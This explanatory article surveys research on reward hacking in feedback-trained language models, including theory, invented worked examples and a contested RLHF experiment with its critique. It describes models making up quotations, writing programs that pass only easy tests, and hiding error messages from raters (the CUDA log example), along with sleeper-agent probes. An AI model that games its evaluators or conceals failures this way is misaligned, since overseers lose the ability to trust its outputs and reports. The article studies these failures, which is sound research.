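# Evidence that feedback-trained models already exploit gaps in human evaluation

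## Training on human judgement, and the point where judgement fails

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. It can then imitate nearly any kind of writing, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question correctly, or at all. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, which requires a signal of which outputs are good. People can provide this signal by rating outputs, or an automatic test can replace them.

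Human ratings and automated tests are imperfect measures of what developers want. A rater approves an answer that looks right, and a test passes a program that works on the tested inputs. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, so a model can improve its score by being right more often or by making errors that the rater or the test misses. How far current models already do the latter is an empirical question. It leads to the harder question of whether there are tasks on which people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones.

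### How feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors and turned the company's GPT-3 model into InstructGPT in three steps.

The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them; this set held about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. In the usual formulation the difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output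 B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split among raters, and if A scores one point higher, it predicts that about 73% will prefer A. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no human labels, so the contractors' judgement influenced the language model only through the reward model's imitation of it.

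Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reducing such errors is a fair example of what human feedback does well, because a rater can catch them by comparing the answer with the text. But the contractors ranked outputs by preference, which depends on tone, length and layout as well as truth. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The reward is, in his words, "at best a proxy objective", so developers usually restrain the optimisation, for instance with a penalty on drifting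 far from the starting model.

Training on automatic tests is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert traces to work he took part in during the autumn of 2024. Instead of a reward model, it uses a short program called the verifier, which compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the expected output. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this change as an attempt to stop models from gaming the reward model. Dropping the reward model does remove one weakness, but the tests cover only the cases their writers thought to include.

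Test coverage can be very thin. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) counted an average of 3.1 tests per problem in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, against 105.4 in an extended version of the same set. A program that passes the few original tests gets the full reward even if it fails on other inputs. Raters' random mistakes tend to average out over a training run, but this error does not, because the same faulty program is rewarded every time.

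### Three rewards and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. It distinguishes three rewards that are ordinarily all called "the reward".

The oracle reward is what the developers actually want, which for a factual question or a program is correctness. Experts working together without a time limit can usually approximate it, but they are too expensive for routine training. The human reward is the approval of a real rater, typically one person with a few minutes to spend. The training reward is the automatic stand-in that training optimises, such as the score from a reward model.

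The human reward differs from the oracle reward because raters take shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. The training reward can also differ from the human reward, often in cruder ways. Wen and colleagues give the example of a 2017 summarising model whose training reward, ROUGE, measured word overlap with a reference summary. The model scored well with barely readable summaries. No rater would have accepted them, so the fault was easy to see.

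The more troublesome case is when the reward model and the human raters make the same errors. A reward model learns from raters and inherits their weaknesses. If confident rhetoric sways the raters, the reward model will score rhetoric highly, the language model will produce more of it, and the raters who check the finished model will approve. Every score the developers can see will rise, while the oracle reward, which they rarely measure, may not. With automatic tests the chain is shorter, because the tests themselves serve as the measure of correctness. A human may review the output afterwards, and may or may not notice what the tests missed.

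Reward hacking means scoring well on the training or test signal without doing the intended task. Examples include the unreadable summary, the persuasive wrong answer and the coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to judge its code. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) adopts a stricter formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if one possible version of a model scores higher than another on the stand-in but lower on the true objective. Everyday usage also counts a model whose score rises while its real performance does not improve.

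### False positives and discrimination

To check whether an evaluator can still tell correct outputs from wrong ones, one has to measure its approval rate for each group separately, because the overall approval rate combines them. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves. Discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index or J, is the approval rate for correct outputs minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one whose approval carries no information about correctness, and negative for one that approves wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

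In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, half of them correct. Raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The developers then train the model to get the raters' approval. Afterwards, half of its outputs are still correct and the raters still approve 70% of those, but they now approve 65% of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
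|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct outputs that raters approve | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve (false positive rate) | 200 (40%) | 325 (65%) |
| Overall approval | 55% | 67.5% |
| Share of approved outputs that are correct | about 64% | about 52% |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A developer who tracks approval sees a gain of 12.5 percentage points, all of it from wrong answers. Before training, about 64% of approved outputs were correct. After training, 52% are, which is barely better than picking outputs at random. The same raters are applying the same standards, but the kind of error they face has changed. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the particular wrong outputs being evaluated, so a rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate after it.

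Averages can also hide failures on individual tasks. A test suite may reject most wrong programs overall, but its tests for one task may be so weak that a particular wrong program always passes. That program then gets the same reward as a correct one.

### The evaluation crossover

If the false positive rate in the example rose another five points, to 70%, discrimination would be zero. Approved outputs would be correct exactly as often as unapproved ones, and the developers could learn nothing about correctness from the raters. "Evaluation crossover" has no settled definition in the literature. Here it means the point at which a given evaluator's discrimination on a given kind of task falls to about zero, so that training for approval no longer favours correctness.

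Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give formal support for drawing the line at zero. In their mathematical model of a common form of reinforcement learning with an error-prone checker, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Above zero, wrong answers die out, however slowly. At zero, training has no systematic effect on accuracy, and below zero it makes the model worse. But a positive J does not guarantee improvement in practice, because the analysis treats the checker's error rates as fixed, and these can change as the model's wrong answers change. Moya and colleagues study a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so J stays above zero as long as the checker rejects any wrong answers. Even so, they find that reward can rise while correctness falls if the model shifts towards the accepted errors faster than total acceptance grows.

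Whether people can judge a model's output depends partly on the task. The same model can write a summary that anyone could check against the source and a proof that very few people could follow. But people often describe the failure of human judgement as if it depended only on the model. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led an alignment team at OpenAI, wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", a line repeated in Transformer's news article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* That may well be true as a forecast, but it suggests that there is a single moment when a model becomes too capable for people to supervise.

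Some tasks are much harder to supervise than others. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a task without clear criteria may still be easy to supervise. For example, people cannot easily specify what makes a picture contain a bus, but they easily recognise one. The paper is concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future system. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on those tasks. The size of the task also matters. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, the measured gap due to reward hacking never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some programs over 25,000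 lines. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, however. More capable models generally had smaller gaps, contrary to what one would expect if the problem simply grew with capability.

Whether people can judge a task depends as much on who they are and how long they have as on the task itself, so a claim about human judgement should specify both. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts try to get expert-quality results from a model that knows more than they do. The researchers needed a task that people could not do well unaided, so they took questions about short stories that any educated adult can answer after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, and cut the time to 5 minutes. Without help, four of the five participants then averaged 49%, while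 the fifth scored 89% on the same questions under the same limit.

The crossover has partly arrived if discrimination is near zero for some combinations of task, evaluator and time budget and clearly above zero for others. In the invented example, discrimination falls from 0.30 to 0.05, which approaches the crossover but does not quite reach it.

It also matters which evaluator has failed. The evaluator as used is the rater or test that training relies on. The best available evaluator is the most reliable check anyone could make with more time, expertise, information or tools. In Zhang's experiment, the evaluator as used was the original set of about three tests per problem, and the hundred extra tests came closer to the best available. The extra tests were still not fully reliable. Zhang audited the 2,821 cases from one model family in which the original tests had rewarded a program that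 the extra tests failed, and he could confirm bugs in about 48% of them.

If only the evaluator in use has crossed over, developers can fix the problem by spending more on checking, if they decide it is worth the expense. If the best available evaluator has crossed over too, more spending won't produce a reliable signal until someone invents a better method. This second situation is difficult to observe directly in an experiment, because researchers can measure discrimination only if they already know which outputs are correct, and to know that they need a more reliable check. Almost any experiment that demonstrates a crossover will therefore do so for an evaluator weaker than the researcher's own.

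### Four questions for any study

Studies of this problem differ too much in design for their headline numbers to be compared directly. Four questions help establish what each study is evidence for.

1. Did the developers train the model on the judgement that it exploits? A model may fool a rater for reasons that have nothing to do with feedback. Zhang found that base models, before any reinforcement learning, already produced the same wrong outputs that the weak tests went on to reward. Without a comparison of that kind, a high false positive rate shows that the evaluator is weak and leaves open whether training made matters worse.

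2. Did the errors mislead real people, or only an automatic stand-in? Wen and colleagues regard exploitation of the training reward alone as the less harmful case, since people who recognise a bad output can still reject it. A model that has learned to satisfy a test suite may be quite unable to get past a programmer who reads the code.

3. Would more time, information, expertise or tools have caught the error? If a rater with an hour would have seen what a rater with three minutes missed, the study has found a limit of the evaluator as used. Many experiments impose tight limits on purpose, and it is then a matter of judgement how closely those limits resemble the conditions under which companies collect their ratings.

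4. Who found the error in the end, and by what means? Moya and colleagues prove, for a fixed checker that wrongly accepts some answers, that the complete record of a training run gives no help in detecting those answers, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Someone has to bring in knowledge of correctness from outside, through an audit, a stricter test or a user's complaint. How long that took, and how much of it was luck, gives some idea of how many similar errors may remain, and published cases cannot settle the matter, since they include only the errors that somebody found.

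## What theory predicts when a fallible judge trains a model

RLHF has two weak points, the raters and the reward model that imitates them, and theorists have mostly studied them separately. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed raters who cannot see everything a model did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise hard against an imperfect reward model.

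### Raters who see only part of what happened

Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything. If they do, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour, because the probability that a rater prefers one outcome to another shows how much more the rater values it. Lang and colleagues change just this assumption. In their model, the rater sees only a trace of the agent's actions, such as a log file. The rater estimates how likely each possible series of actions is, given the trace, and judges the trace by the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

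A reward model trained on such judgements learns how good events look to the rater. Lang and colleagues write J for the average true value of what a policy does (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions) and J_obs for the average value that the rater assigns after seeing the trace. Developers want a high J, but training rewards a high J_obs. In some cases the rater overestimates what happened and in others underestimates it, and the two errors account for the whole difference:

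J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The paper defines both failures relative to a truly optimal policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and J_obs are both higher than the optimal policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and J are both lower, so that it informs the rater better but does the work worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

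They prove that if the most approved policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy gets less approval, then the most approved policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same trace. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the most approved one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows, and the right side can grow only through more overestimation or less underestimation.

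When each output is either right or wrong and the rater either approves or rejects it, average overestimation is the false positive rate times the share of outputs that are wrong.

### A log that hides errors

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point. If the CUDA installation also succeeds, the total is 11, and if it fails visibly, the total is −4. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is the rater's extra penalty for concealment.

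Suppose the log confirms the drivers and does not mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. If the rater gives concealment a probability of p_H, the log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure looks like what it is, −4. Hiding failures therefore earns more approval whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

For illustration, let the installation succeed half the time and let r be 5, which puts the threshold at 50% suspicion.

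| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 20% suspicion | Apparent value at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |

A trusting rater gives the highest marks to a policy that hides its errors, even though that policy is worth no more than one that doesn't try. If the rater's suspicion is 60%, the honest policy gets the highest marks instead.

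More suspicion does not always help. If the installation succeeds only one time in five, the agent should stop after the drivers, since trying CUDA is worth −1 on average. But the rater at 60% suspicion takes the resulting short log for a cover-up and values it at −5, so training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, no level of trust produces the right behaviour, which is to install a software package with default logging that records only failures. A rater who trusts an empty log will reward an agent that skips the installation, and one who distrusts it will reward an agent that produces a long log the rater would rather not read.

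Lang and colleagues ran small simulations with a synthetic rater. The behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four cases in the logging example. These simulations check the mathematics but do not show how language models behave.

The model also assumes an ideal rater who weighs every possibility and holds a fixed belief about how the agent tends to act. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to do at least as badly. They also show that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They call that case unrealistic, but it suggests that raters who learn an agent's habits would be harder to fool. Finally, the theorem covers only missing information, so it does not apply to a rater who can see a whole proof but cannot follow it, though that rater may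 well be in a similar position.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues studied the other weak point, the reward model. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the rater. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

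They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any further training. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fitted formulas are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β.

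The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and the gain reaches zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n therefore over-optimises slowly as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards.

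Under the assumptions that Gao and colleagues examine, simple random noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They attribute the observed decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. The larger language model's gold score did not peak noticeably earlier than the smaller one's, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

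Later work has supported the general pattern more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted well too, but a quadratic in d had a similar error. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

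Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the amount of data matters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The return on extra ratings is therefore poor. Doubling the gain through data alone would mean raising M to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. K should grow only in proportion to log M, and optimising beyond that risks over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments closely, with R² of at least 0.97 when labels were free of noise, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did about as well. The trend also survived random noise that reversed a third of the labels.

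None of these three studies used people as the final standard, and Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a language model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, because the gold model stands in for the rater, the curves cannot show cases in which the rater is wrong. A perfect copy of the rater would eliminate the decline in the gold score but would not reduce deceptive inflation.

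### Why an incentive is not yet an effect

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion, that reward hacking is a structural result of finite evaluation and cannot be removed by better engineering. They adapt an economic model of employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work. In their version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its output, and the evaluator scores only some of them. If the scores influence the agent at all, it puts less effort into the unscored qualities than the developers would choose. Wang and Huang expect reward hacking to get worse as agents gain tools, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, for example, and a hundred form 4,950.

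This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that effort spent on one quality never improves the score for another. That assumption excludes a very common situation, in which the easiest way to make an answer look right is to get it right. The neglect could also be severe or negligible, depending on how much the scores drive the agent's behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more useful condition. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any unwanted property that an output either has or lacks. Applied to wrong answers, it reads:

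Change in the share of wrong answers = p(1 − p)(m_wrong − m_right) / Z

Here p is the share of wrong answers before optimisation. Each m is the average of e^(s × reward) within its group, where s is the strength of optimisation, and Z is the same average over all answers. Wrong answers become more common only if m_wrong is larger than m_right. The factor p(1 − p) also makes the change smaller if the starting model's answers are almost all right or almost all wrong.

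An invented case shows how the effect of training can depend on how often a model produces errors that fool the judge. Half of the model's answers are wrong, and every right answer gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten wrong answers get 0, but the rest are highly persuasive and get 3. Right answers still earn more on average, and under weak optimisation (s = 0.5) the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 45%. Under stronger optimisation (s = 2) the persuasive errors dominate, and the share rises to 85%. If only one wrong answer in a thousand is persuasive, the same stronger optimisation cuts the share to 16%, even though the judge has the same weakness. The rare errors would dominate only under far stronger optimisation.

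A more capable model has less to gain from hiding errors on a given task. In the CUDA example, the extra approval from hiding errors is (1 − p)[5 − p_H(5 + r)], where p is now the chance that the installation succeeds. With the values used in the table and a suspicion of 20%, hiding errors gains 1.5 points if half the installations succeed and 0.03 if 99% do. Hiding errors still earns the highest approval in the second case, but real training stops well short of the optimum and might never find so small an advantage. Developers also give more capable models harder tasks, so it is not obvious whether the incentive to hide errors grows or shrinks over time.

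These arguments do not require a model that intends to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" for behaviour that systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and the agent in their simulations is a simple table of actions and expected rewards. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model at all, but if some of its answers happen to be persuasive and wrong, choosing the highest-scoring answer is enough to favour them. A model that deliberately manipulated its evaluator would be a different case. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do that, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

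## Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In theory, a fallible judge can reward convincing errors. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training finds such errors, and whether errors that fool a reward model also fool people. Wen and colleagues published the main study with human evaluators in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained two small language models with RLHF and had 45 people judge outputs from before and after training. The models were barely more often correct after training, but the evaluators approved more of their outputs and became markedly worse at spotting the wrong ones.

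Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for a model becoming more convincing when it is wrong, without its developers intending this. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write vulnerable code. A sceptic can object that nobody trains a real product that way. The study was important because it claimed that standard training has the same effect, but a later critique disputes that claim.

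### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

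Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference solutions. They then compared these fine-tuned models before and after reinforcement learning.

They tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers with arguments, from an earlier project that gave those people no time limit. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users give two models the same prompt and choose the better response.

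For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by running it on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest unit tests, the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

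The researchers hired 45 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. After a trial round, they dropped people who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's opinions, which left 35 evaluators for the reading answers and ten for the programs. Those judging reading answers had three minutes per item, with the passage on the screen. Those judging programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

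### How the evaluators' judgement changed

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' verdicts did.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
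| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value, paired t-test | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that people approved and correct outputs that they rejected. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the increase. The paired t-test compares each evaluator's error rate on the two versions, to check that a few easily misled people did not produce the result. The two reading results hold up fairly well on this test. The programming result comes from only ten people and is only just significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

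Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the change either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, and those tests were more varied.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of discrimination, the approval rate for right outputs minus the rate for wrong ones. If half of the outputs are right, discrimination equals 1 minus twice the error rate, and the reading model was right about half the time both before and after training. Discrimination fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 under the general reward model. It fell from about 0.14 to −0.17 under the task-specific one, so the evaluators would have done better to reverse their verdicts. The estimates rest on 250 questions, which the researchers reweighted because they had deliberately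 oversampled those where both versions of the model were right or both were wrong. The exact values are uncertain, but those after training are close to the evaluation crossover or beyond it.

On the same assumption, the changes in approval and error imply that approval of right answers rose by about 2 points under the general reward model and fell by about 10 under the task-specific one. If training had simply made all the model's arguments more fluent, approval of right answers should have risen along with approval of wrong ones.

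A similar calculation for programming is less reliable because it has to combine figures from different subsets of the problems. If about 35% of the programs were correct, discrimination fell from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.1.

The researchers also trained models on the oracle reward, which rewards only correct answers and programs that pass every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

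The time limits affect how far the result generalizes. Nobody can read 4,000 words carefully in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on the model's argument to find the relevant passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They argue that the time limits are realistic because much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it.

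### How the wrong outputs got through

Before RLHF, the reading model already made up evidence, but its quotations were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible.

One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with supposed quotations from the passage that included named economists and dollar amounts. An evaluator agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so checking the quotations against the passage would not have exposed the error.

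The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. This happened even when the trained model's program was worse. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was clearly organised, and the evaluator could find the mistake in a short function.

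The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which led evaluators to read the code less and test it more. The programs also contained fewer of the lines that evaluators looked for first, such as those that might read past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. But a simpler explanation may suffice, since training rewarded programs for passing simple tests and people also write simple tests. A program that works on easy inputs and fails on hard ones would pass both sets of tests, even if the model had learned nothing about people.

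The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Earlier researchers had developed such a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. They built the probe from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Given one flawed program and one sound one from the sleeper agent, the probe would pick out the flawed one 99.3% of the time.

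A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF, even when Wen and colleagues used a more flexible classifier and picked the best of many settings. The sleeper agent had learned two distinct ways of behaving, and a probe can detect the difference between them. A model that had drifted towards programs that pass easy tests may have no such difference to detect, particularly if it doesn't internally represent which of its programs are wrong. The failure is therefore poor evidence that the model was hiding anything, but it does show that a probe's success on a model built to deceive is a weak guarantee that it will detect ordinary errors.

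### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment did not test standard RLHF. When they reran the study's code, reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

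Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason and found two problems. First, the code cut the language model's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. These classifications come from only one model, but they carry some weight because GPT-4o had answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full text.

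Second, the reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's answer with its argument, but not the passage. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs without a passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

In most cases the language model could not know the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so the language model had little chance to learn it. It could still improve how its argument sounded. Wen and colleagues measured near-constant accuracy, which is what Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts for a checker with zero discrimination.

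Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which was too long for Llama 2, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts, telling the language model to reason before answering and the reward model to assess whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. Their training curve instead shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned to finish its answers in the required format. Some of the change during training may therefore reflect formatting.

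This repair changed three things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, undoing some of the changes to separate their effects. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains much of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which means the newer model or the new prompts had been enough to remove it.

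The cause of the reward hacking therefore remains unknown. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing information, but their ablation contradicts this. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. The prompts could well matter, because they describe a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story. If those marks remained during the ablation, a reward model without the story could still have penalised invented quotations, which were among the original model's most effective tricks.

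The rerun has other limits, most of which the critics acknowledge. It covered only one of the three set-ups. The critics did not rerun the task-specific reward model, though it had also been trained without the story, or retrain the programming model. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, which was all their budget allowed.

More importantly, they did not ask any people to judge the outputs. Their result shows that the repaired training made the model right more often, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became easier or harder to spot. If, for example, people still approved 70% of the wrong answers, and 28% of answers were wrong, about 20 in every 100 answers would be both wrong and approved. Before training, with 51% wrong and the 46.7% false positive rate from the original study, about 24 would be. Users would encounter slightly fewer convincing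 errors, even though each error had become more convincing.

### The reply, and what survives

The LessWrong version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because a reward model without the passage imitates people who have too little time to check a long article against every answer. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that only the richest laboratories can always avoid this. They also maintain that the sophistry was unintended, even if the reward had exploitable flaws, because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples, or explicitly rewarded deception.

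Their argument about intention is sound. Nearly every reward has exploitable flaws, and if that were enough to make misbehaviour intended, almost no reward hacking would count as unintended. Their defence of the design's realism is less convincing. Their reply describes the study as a "model organism", the usual term for a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. The paper presents the same experiment as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that the code cut the stories. A developer who found that the reward model could not see the document under discussion would probably treat it as a bug.

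The comparison with hurried raters also fits only partly, because the study's evaluators could look up quotations in the passage, which the reward model could not do. But they still approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, so having the passage on screen for three minutes did little to prevent mistakes.

The critique doesn't undermine that measurement. Whatever made the model persuasive, paid and screened evaluators found its errors much harder to detect than the starting model's, and the rerun has no bearing on their verdicts. The reading experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens when the reward carries almost no information about correctness, but weak evidence of how often rewards are that uninformative in normal RLHF.

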